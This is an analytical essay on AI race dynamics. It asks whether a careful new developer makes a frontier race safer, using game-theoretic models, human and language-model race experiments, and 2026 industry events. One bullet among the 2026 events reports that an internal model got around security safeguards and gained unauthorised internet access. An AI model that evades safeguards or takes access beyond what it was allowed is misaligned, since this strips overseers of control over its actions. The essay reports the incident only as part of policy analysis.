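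With a prize of this size, a lab has the strongest reason to hurry when its chance of winning is one in three. A fourth lab pushes each incumbent's chance below that, so the incumbents slow down slightly when each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger.

With a larger prize, the fourth lab would make the incumbents speed up instead. If a lab's business were worth nothing unless it won, the gain would be κ(1 − p), which rises whenever a new competitor lowers p, so every entrant would make the incumbents speed up. This is a problem for the case for careful entry, which is most persuasive when a great deal depends on who wins.

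#### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan's main calibration, with three labs and a prize three times the value of each lab's business, lies exactly on the boundary. If one lab slows down slightly, the others don't react. If it slows almost to a standstill, each of the other two has nearly an even chance of winning, and their reason to hurry weakens. They cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that slowed all three labs this much would lower the risk to 6%, so the lab acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

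The rivals' slowdown accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points by which the risk fell. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, because the restrained lab had almost stopped adding danger of its own.

The common rule in this comparison covers only one country's labs. Lifland argues that reaching very low risk probably requires international coordination, because it would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". A country that slowed down alone could be in much the same position as Gan's restrained lab.

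### Adding a slow lab instead of slowing one down

The risk falls from 75% to 57% when an incumbent slows down. The baseline for entry is different: a race between the other two labs alone. If each lab's danger is fixed, Gan's formulas imply that those two would also put about 35% of their compute into capability research. A third lab that entered and hardly advanced would therefore leave their pace almost unchanged, and the risk would again be 57%. Entry would thus raise the risk by about one percentage point, whereas slowing an incumbent to the same pace would lower it by 18 points.

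The comparison is worse for an entrant that moves faster:

| Third lab's research share | Research share of the other two | Risk of catastrophe | Change if the third lab was a fast incumbent | Change if the third lab is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | −18 points | +1 point |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | −10 points | +9 points |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | −7 points | +12 points |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 0 | +19 points |

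An entrant whose share of compute used for capability research was a fifth of a fully racing lab's would still raise the risk by about 12 percentage points. Part of the increase comes from the entrant's own work, and part comes from the incumbents, who raise their share from 35% to 46%. Even a slow entrant adds speed to the race, whereas restraint by a lab already in the race reduces it.

But Gan's model leaves out much of what a careful entrant is supposed to offer. Labs compete for commercial leadership, and any lab can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins, so a careful winner doesn't prevent the others from causing one. Every lab also spends the same 5% of its compute on safety. The last column therefore shows the harm from entry without counting any benefit from a safer winner, better safety research or a good example for other labs.

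For a careful developer that has already entered, the relevant comparison is with three fast labs. Its founders could still do a lot of good by slowing down, even if they decide that entering was a mistake. In Gan's model, slowing almost to a standstill would lower the risk nearly as much as leaving the race.

### What rivals learn from an entrant

An entrant can also speed up its rivals if they learn from its work, even if their motives stay the same. Arbel and Tokson (2026) call AI knowledge "leaky" in *The AI Race Isn't Real* and argue that a leader's progress often helps its competitors catch up.

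Knowledge can spread between developers in several ways. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies hire each other's researchers. Developers also train models on the output of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. Even a release with few technical details can help rivals by showing that an approach works. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later.

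Rivals can also gain such knowledge from safety-motivated developers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, ran distillation campaigns against its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

The number of months any of this saved is much harder to estimate. DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning models before o1 appeared, since researchers had long suspected that models would do better if they could compute for longer before answering. If Anthropic hadn't existed, the three Chinese developers might have relied more on OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's V3 model, for instance, repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. An entrant speeds up its rivals only to the extent that they learn something from it sooner than they would have elsewhere.

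In some technologies, the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. They argue that these technologies depend on factories, enormous investment and practical manufacturing knowledge, while AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and recruitment. But training a frontier model also takes a lot of investment and hardware, so a competitor that learns a new method may not be able to use it immediately.

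Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of how much a spillover could raise the risk. If a new method let every lab arrive a month earlier, their chances of winning would stay the same, because those depend only on the gaps between arrival dates. But every lab would lose a month of safety learning, which in a full-speed race would raise the risk from 75% to about 77%.

The labs in the model would then cut research compute until takeoff again lasted 18 months, because the new method doesn't change how much safety they demand in return for a month's delay. This would remove the extra risk. Real developers probably wouldn't respond to a better method by doing less research. After o1, according to Arbel and Tokson, competitors shifted their efforts to the approach that OpenAI had shown to work.

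Spillovers also reduce the reward for racing, since a lab gains less from a discovery that its rivals will soon share. In Gan's extreme case, every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, so no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances the whole industry, so the lab takes the full resulting hazard into account. Three labs would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule, and the risk would fall to 6%.

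In practice, research is published late, some of it stays private, and what is published also helps foreign rivals. If only the entrant published its capability research, this would not cause the slowdown in Gan's extreme case, because the incumbents would still keep their own discoveries private and compete for the lead. The entrant could publish only its safety research, but competitors could still learn about its other work by querying its models and hiring its staff.

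### What rivals have done so far

Incumbents reacted to a new competitor when DeepSeek released R1, though DeepSeek's entry was not motivated by safety. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms", or emergency teams of engineers, to work out how DeepSeek had built the model. This looks like a case of strategic complements, but Meta may just have been learning from a useful discovery. The war rooms also aren't evidence that Meta spent more on AI overall or less on safety.

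Anthropic's claims to have influenced its rivals concern caution more than speed. One example is its responsible scaling policy, a type of policy that sets out how a developer will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will use. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives this some support. It dates the first policies to September 2023 and counts twelve companies that have published one.

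But sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Governments may therefore have prompted some of the policies that Amodei attributes to Anthropic's example. A company can also adopt a policy on testing and safeguards without slowing its AI development.

The events of 2026 come closer to testing whether slower development spreads:

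- In July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a security breach led OpenAI to pause its model training.
- In September, Amodei called for slower AI progress. Altman and Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes.
- Also in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports this delay and the events of November.
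- On November 30, Anthropic announced its training delay. Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within a few months of each other, as they would if their speeds were strategic complements, meaning that each company slows down when its rival does. But OpenAI's delays followed its own security incidents, and Amodei described Anthropic's as a precaution that no incident had prompted. Both companies were also worried that models were becoming more capable faster than people were learning to control them, so they might have slowed down at about the same time even if neither was responding to the other.

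OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement by proposing limits, which is different from slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A firm could therefore sincerely support a common rule and still race until one exists. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, so its rivals had reason to wonder who would benefit.

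In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so they still have just as much to gain from going faster.

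To isolate the effect of a careful entrant, researchers would need to know what its rivals would have done without it, given the same danger and prize. They can't make this comparison in the AI industry, but they can come closer in experiments.

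## What experiments and simulated populations show

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid pairs of people to act as rival companies in a simplified AI race. The experiment shows how people respond when a rival takes risks or pulls ahead. Every race had two competitors, so the results can't show what a third would do.

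### People racing in pairs

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in the short term. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

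A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The more often it had chosen Unsafe, the higher this risk was. A winner that had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The loser faced no such risk, however often it had chosen Unsafe.

For players who make the same choice in every round, Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these expected earnings in points:

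| Setback risk if always Unsafe | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, two Safe players earn much more than two Unsafe ones, but a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe still earns more by choosing Unsafe.

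A player that always chooses Safe is also easy to beat. In a nine-round race, a rival that chooses Unsafe once and Safe otherwise finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, the rival's risk of a setback is only 10%, so it can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if it always chose Safe.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance: people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions.

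In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it is no longer clear once the analysis adjusts for age, sex, nationality and willingness to gamble. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

#### What predicted risky choices

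The rival's last choice was a better predictor. If a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next when the rival had also chosen Safe, the main estimate puts that chance at about 65% when the rival had chosen Unsafe, as one would expect if risk-taking were a strategic complement. But in the type of analysis that the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the figure is 57% and the effect falls just short of statistical significance.

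The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

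The game also never produced a leader that was safer than its rival, because all players moved at the same speed when they chose Safe and could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often. The data therefore can't show how people would react to a competitor that was both safer and further ahead, which is the position many founders of careful developers hope their companies will hold.

### Language models in the same race

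In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven large language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game against copies of themselves, then compared the models with the human players.

In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but its choices hardly depended on the rival's last choice, which was the best predictor of what people did next. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

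People also differed from each other much more than copies of the same model did. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three, all mostly Safe.

Pham and colleagues then ran races with three, four and five companies, using two small OpenAI models. The table gives the share of choices that were Unsafe:

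| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies increased. But Pham and colleagues ran no matching races with two companies, and the payoffs changed with the number of competitors. All the companies share a market worth 4 points per round, and choosing Safe reduces a company's payoff by 1 point. If everyone chooses Safe, each of three companies earns a third of a point per round, each of four earns nothing, and each of five loses a fifth of a point. They therefore don't claim to have measured the effect of adding a company.

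In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position. The wording of the instructions mattered much more than position. Across the models tested, describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

Some models may also have misunderstood the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven models. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the race only 22% of the time. A model's choices in such a game are therefore weak evidence about what a company would do, even if the company uses that model for advice.

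### Strategies that spread by copying

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies become common when people copy whoever is doing well, instead of calculating the best response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied it to an AI race in which some players always follow safety precautions, some never do, and reciprocators start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

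Players meet in races and compare their earnings. A player copies another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more the other player earned and β measures how strongly success influences copying. If β is 2, a player almost always copies somebody who earned 3 points more. If β is 0.01, even a lead of 50 points raises the chance of being copied only from 50% to 62%.

#### When the prize is near

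If the race will end soon, the final prize matters far more than anything players earn on the way. Suppose the prize is 100 points, and players who ignore safety move 1.5 times as fast but lose everything with probability p. Han and colleagues measure earnings per round, so winning 100 points 1.5 times as fast is equivalent to winning 150 points at the slower speed.

Two safe players get 50 each, and two unsafe players get 75 × (1 − p) each. If a safe player meets an unsafe one, the unsafe player gets 150 × (1 − p) and the safe player gets nothing. If p is above 33%, the players are better off when everyone is safe. But when a player is equally likely to meet either type, safe players average 25 and unsafe ones average 112.5 × (1 − p), so safety tends to spread only if p is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, players who copy each other end up in a race that leaves all of them worse off.

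Reciprocators do no better here, because one that meets an unsafe player falls behind in the first round and never catches up. Unconditional risk-taking therefore spreads whether or not the population includes reciprocators.

More competitors make the problem worse. With N players who move *s* times as fast when they ignore safety, the risk needed for safety to spread is

1 − 1/(s × N × H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

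At a speed of 1.5, safety tends to spread only if the risk from ignoring it exceeds 78% with two players, 88% with three, 92% with four and 94% with five. At a risk of 85%, for instance, it would tend to spread in races between two players but not between three. A safe player gets a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too, which becomes less likely as their number grows. The model draws any extra player from the same population as the others, so the result applies to adding a typical competitor rather than an especially careful one.

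#### When the prize is distant

In a very long race, the final prize hardly matters compared with what players earn in each round. Reciprocators then do much better, because they lose very little by being slower in the first round. Han and colleagues' formulas imply that, with the same round earnings as in the human experiment and no outside monitoring, reciprocators tend to replace unsafe players if the risk is above 25%. Players who are always safe tend to do so only if the risk is above 64%.

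*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, concludes that reciprocity can sustain safety in a race whose finish is far off, even when unsafe development is hard to monitor. But reciprocators still have to see what their rivals did in the previous round. Outsiders can see when an AI company releases a model much more easily than they can see how thoroughly the company tested it.

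The same paper warns that telling people that powerful AI is close could speed up the race and reduce precautions. A careful developer that enters because it expects powerful AI soon may have to say so to attract staff and money, and its rivals will hear it too.

#### How well copying explains what people did

Fernández Domingos and Han built a similar model of their own experiment and added a strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies the rival. With strong copying, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk, according to Pham and colleagues' reconstruction. People's actual figures were 64%, 56% and 56%. To get closer to these figures, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying very noisy (β = 0.01). The model may still identify which strategies have an advantage, but it poorly predicts how strongly people respond to that advantage.

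### Committed safe players on a network

In the models described so far, every player is equally likely to race against every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues instead placed players on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), so that each player races against its neighbours and can copy only them. Players either always followed safety precautions or never did.

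On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. But on networks where a few players had far more connections than the rest, unsafe play became less common in short races. This improvement largely disappeared when the researchers divided each player's earnings by its number of connections. The improvement therefore seems to depend on well-connected players taking part in more races and so earning more, which makes others more likely to copy them.

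Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some players always play safe, whatever they earned, starting with the best connected. In short races with a 50% risk of disaster, unsafe play fell sharply as the most connected players were converted, but converting less connected players afterwards reduced it much less. In very long races, converting only the best-connected of the 1,000 players was usually enough to make the whole population play safe.

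These committed players are the closest thing in the studies to a careful entrant. But they replace existing players, so the number of competitors stays the same, and they are more like incumbents that become careful. In Gan's model, that change also helps much more than adding a slow lab.

A newcomer would probably also start with less influence. Cimpeanu and colleagues grew some of their networks using a standard method in which each new player arrives with only two connections, and the largest hubs are usually players that joined early. An entrant would need to become a major competitor before it could have a hub's influence, and by then it might have sped up the race.

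The frontier AI industry also looks more like a small group in which everyone competes with everyone else than like a network of 1,000 players. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made 10% of players always play safe in a population where everyone was connected, the others hardly changed their behaviour. They suggest that such players could have more influence if people copied success less strictly and sometimes tried new strategies, which is closer to how people behaved in the experiment.

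### Private setbacks and shared catastrophes

In the human experiment, one player's recklessness couldn't destroy the other's earnings, so losing was much safer than it would be in a real catastrophe. At a maximum risk of 90%, a reciprocator that meets a player who always chooses Unsafe can expect about 17 points, compared with 7 if it had chosen Unsafe from the start. The reciprocator makes the same risky choices as its rival after the first round but finishes half a step behind, so only the rival can suffer a setback.

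Han and colleagues also studied disasters that spread from unsafe players to their safe rivals. In short races this makes little difference, because a safe player that loses the prize has almost nothing left to lose. In long races it makes safety harder to sustain, because staying safe no longer protects a player from a reckless rival, and safe players lose part of the advantage that led others to copy them. If the safe rival loses everything too, the risk of disaster needed for reciprocators to spread rises from 25% to 50%, and for players who are always safe from 64% to 74%.

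Even this version counts only the competitors' losses. In the short-race example, Han and colleagues treat unsafe development as better for the group whenever the risk is below 33%, a range they call the "innovation zone". Counting only the competitors' losses may be reasonable for a failed product, but human extinction would be a far greater loss than the developers' earnings.

### What this means for a careful entrant

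None of these studies randomly adds a careful player to some races and not others, so they can suggest how an entrant might affect its rivals but can't show whether its arrival makes a race safer.

An entrant that pulls ahead could lead its rivals to take more risks to catch up. The human experiment gives this only modest support, and gives more support to the idea that people respond to what a competitor has just done. If companies behave the same way, an entrant that visibly cuts corners may do more damage than a careful one that is equally far ahead.

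An entrant that takes precautions when its rivals do could help sustain safety, especially if the race is long and rivals can see each other's precautions. But such an entrant also retaliates against reckless rivals by becoming reckless itself, which endangers everyone, including the entrant, when the danger is shared. An entrant that never retaliates avoids this problem, but in the two-player game a rival can beat it by skipping precautions just once.

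A direct test would randomly assign people to races with two ordinary players, three ordinary players, or two ordinary players and a third who always chooses Safe. One player's setback would wipe out everyone's earnings. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of adding a competitor, and comparing the last two would show how much of that effect the third player's caution can undo. In some races, the cautious player should also move faster than the others, so that people would finally face a rival who is ahead without having taken risks.

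## When a lead buys time for safety

A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival could, in principle, stop for three months of safety work and still finish first. This is a common reason for wanting a careful developer in the lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to make choices that fit its mission.

A lead helps safety only if it is large enough to discourage the rivals behind and the leader knows how large it is. The leader must also use it for safety instead of getting further ahead, and rivals must be unable to erase it by stealing or copying the leader's work. Even a careful new developer can shorten the lead.

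### How much safety a lead can pay for

Armstrong and colleagues solved a version of their model in which every team knows every other team's capability. As before, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

Suppose the most capable team has a lead of Δ over the second team and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the second team has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. Overtaking pays only if

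s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as es > Δ

The leader can therefore raise its safety until es equals Δ. Beyond that point the second team would undercut it. The leader's safety level is

s = Δ/e

or complete safety, if Δ is at least as large as e.

If the two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, for instance, the lead is 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. At an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the risk is 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, it chooses complete safety.

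In the formula, the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead and on how much the followers mind losing. The leader's own preferences don't appear, because any leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. A careful team in front is therefore no safer than an ordinary team with the same lead.

Entry makes the average lead smaller. Two teams' random capabilities divide the range from 0 to μ into three pieces of equal average length, so the average lead is μ/3. Three teams divide it into four pieces, and the average lead falls to μ/4. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the third team raises the risk from 67% to 75%. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, it raises the risk from 12% to 17%. With those same values, however, a third team slightly lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability.

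All of this harm comes from entrants that fall between the two incumbents in strength. An entrant weaker than both leaves the lead unchanged, and one stronger than both replaces it with a new lead of the same average size. An entrant in between cuts the average lead from μ/2 to μ/4.

### Followers who don't mind losing

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but a careful entrant might be much happier than the incumbents to see another team build a safe system. As an illustration beyond their model, suppose that rival j is Δ_j behind the leader and has its own enmity, e_j. By the same reasoning, rival j overtakes a leader with safety level s only if e_j × s exceeds Δ_j. The leader must hold off every rival, so its safety level is the smallest Δ_j/e_j.

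Take a leader with a capability of 0.9 and a hostile incumbent with a capability of 0.5. Both incumbents have an enmity of 1. Here is what happens when different entrants join:

| Entrant's capability | Entrant's enmity | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | – | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.0 | Any | 0.1 | 90% |
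| 1.3 | Any | 0.4 | 60% |

An entrant 0.1 behind the leader does no harm if its enmity is at most 0.25, because the leader still has more to fear from the hostile incumbent further back. A hostile entrant at the same distance raises the risk to 90%. But if the leader mistakes a friendly entrant for a hostile one, it will cut its safety anyway.

A friendly entrant does much more harm if it gets slightly ahead. The old leader is then a hostile rival only 0.1 behind, so the entrant has to cut its own safety to 0.1 to stay in front. A lead of 0.4 returns the risk to its level before entry, and only a larger lead reduces it below that level. Founders who want to be at the frontier but expect only a narrow lead would be in the worst position in the table.

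### Whether it helps to know who is ahead

A leader can't rely on a lead it doesn't know about, but knowing rivals' positions can also make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and the stronger one has a capability of 0.9. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.2, it can choose complete safety, but if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.8, it cuts its safety to 0.2.

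Which case matters more depends on the spread of capabilities. With two teams at an enmity of 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the average risk from 56% to 42% when μ is 1, but raises it from 19% to 23% when μ is 2. The effect reverses at a μ of about 1.7. Emery-Xu and colleagues' published condition gives 2.4, apparently because it cubes a term that should be squared. When capabilities are private, the winner cuts corners only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as the range of capabilities widens. When they are public, two strong teams also cut corners if they are close in capability.

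These figures assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part by giving team i, whose score is k_i, the probability of winning

e^(m k_i) / (e^(m k_i) + e^(m k_j))

where the first e in each term is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures decisiveness.

As in the original model, teams are never safer when each knows only its own capability than when none knows any team's capability. Whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how decisive the race is. In the plotted example, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. At that level, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, two equally capable teams gain little by cutting corners, so learning that they are evenly matched reduces safety less.

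A leader that wrongly believes it is behind can waste its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force estimated in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that it was ahead, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

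AI developers can test each other's released models, but they know much less about unreleased work. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share this kind of data, and that the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code. A rival could therefore learn something from the curves about who is ahead, but not the full size of the lead.

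OpenAI proposed using the measure to set limits that every developer would commit to. Such limits could make disclosure worthwhile even if it also revealed a close race. Judging by the models, disclosure without such limits is most likely to backfire when developers are nearly level and a small advantage decides the outcome.

### When the developer behind gambles

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, found that it sometimes does. In its model, a state that has fallen behind can try to use a dangerous technology before the leader has learned how to make it safe.

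Two states learn about the technology in three steps. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of moving up a step, and it can either wait or try to use what it has. Using the most powerful version it can build carries a large risk of disaster, δ_0, while using a version one step below its limit carries a smaller risk, δ_1. A state that reaches the third step can use the technology without risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is its enmity. If there is a disaster, both states receive −1.

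When one state is on the second step and the other is on the first, the state that is behind can use only the basic version, which carries the large risk. If it catches up, it can use a version that is just as powerful but carries only the small risk, so catching up can make it more careful.

Let P be the chance that one attempt with the basic version settles the race, through either a win or a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare the safest equilibrium when the states are a step apart with the safest equilibrium when both are on the second step:

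| Value of e × P | Which position is more dangerous |
|---|---|
| At most 2δ_1 | Neither, because both have zero risk |
| Above 2δ_1 and up to a threshold τ | Both states level on the second step |
| Above τ | One state a step ahead |

The threshold τ lies between 2δ_1 and Q − δ_0 + δ_1, where Q is the chance that an attempt with the second-step version settles the race. The proof requires a low enough δ_1, an intermediate δ_0, and a chance of moving up a step that is either low enough or high enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and numerical calculations gave the same pattern for many other values.

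The product e × P roughly measures what the laggard gains from gambling, since it multiplies the loss it might avoid by the chance of settling the race. Stafford and colleagues plot an example in which δ_1 is 1%. If P is 12.5%, both states wait until the technology is safe as long as enmity is at most 0.16. The laggard gambles only when both enmity and P are near the top of their ranges. A laggard with no real chance of winning has no reason to gamble, and a state that has caught up can compete more safely. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that hates losing and is only moderately far behind.

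A laggard that takes risks can also make the leader less careful. If the leader expects its rival to cause a disaster, it may deploy a riskier version of its own AI to end the race sooner, using none of its lead for safety.

An entrant with low enmity has little reason to gamble when it is behind. The greater danger is that it overtakes a hostile incumbent, which then has a strong reason to gamble. Stafford and colleagues also extended the model to three players, but they only compared positions within a three-player race, so their results don't show what happens when a third player joins a race of two. They suspect that more competitors would add risk. Two rivals who are level may hold back because each hopes to be the first to reach a safe version, and this hope weakens as more competitors join.

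### When the follower keeps going

A leader's caution achieves less if the loser's mistakes can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied this by making the chance of a safe outcome a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, with a weight of γ on the winner and 1 − γ on the loser. When neither state knows anyone's capability, each state's safety level is multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

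or stays at complete safety if the result is still above 1. With μ = 1, an enmity of 1 and a race that the higher score always wins, equal weights cut safety from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. Each state still pays the full competitive cost of its precautions but now gets only part of the benefit.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much a leading country can achieve while a follower country, which starts six months behind, races in parallel. If the leader stops, the follower needs a year to catch up rather than six months, because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The six months and the year are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan derives the 81% by fitting the model to them.

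The leader can therefore pause for a year, move its compute from capability research to safety, and restart just as the follower draws level. It then pulls ahead again because its research is much faster. The value of this year depends on whether the danger in both countries ends once the leader finishes, for instance because the leader's AI can defend against the follower's. If it doesn't, the follower continues until it has built the same dangerous systems.

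| What the leader does | Total risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Total risk if the follower continues to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps its pace but raises its safety share from 5% to 25% | 57% | 99% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
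| Slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |

The safety pause removes 51 percentage points of risk if the first arrival ends the danger, but only 5 if the follower continues. The benefit of a pause depends heavily on using the lead for safety work. A leader that gives its compute to customers for a year gains much less safety and also loses the lead. Moving compute from customers to safety research can lower the risk without slowing the leader down.

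Two of the measures, the risk ceiling and the use of older models, raise total risk, even though they lower the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. They slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally powerful systems with less safety knowledge.

A leader can also slow down too much. To be sure of keeping its lead, it has to use about 0.86% of its compute for capability research. Three labs under a common rule would choose 0.06% if they had no foreign rival, but at that level the follower would overtake the leader after about 14 months.

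#### Copying capabilities and sharing safety

A leader that protects its research can pause for longer. In Gan's model, if the follower copies at half the rate, the leader can pause for about 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. The risk then falls from 29% to 18%, assuming the first arrival ends the danger. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter instead lowers the risk to 24%.

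Companies in the same country probably have less time than Gan's leading country. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months. Compute grows over time, so the follower can repeat the leader's last six months of work faster than the leader did it. By the same formula, a three-month lead would last about two and a half months.

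If the follower is going to continue to the end, the leader can lower the risk by sharing what it learns about safety. In the main scenario, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader would at full speed. If the follower learned at the full rate, total risk with a 12-month pause by the leader would be 62% instead of 94%. If the follower kept its slower rate but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%.

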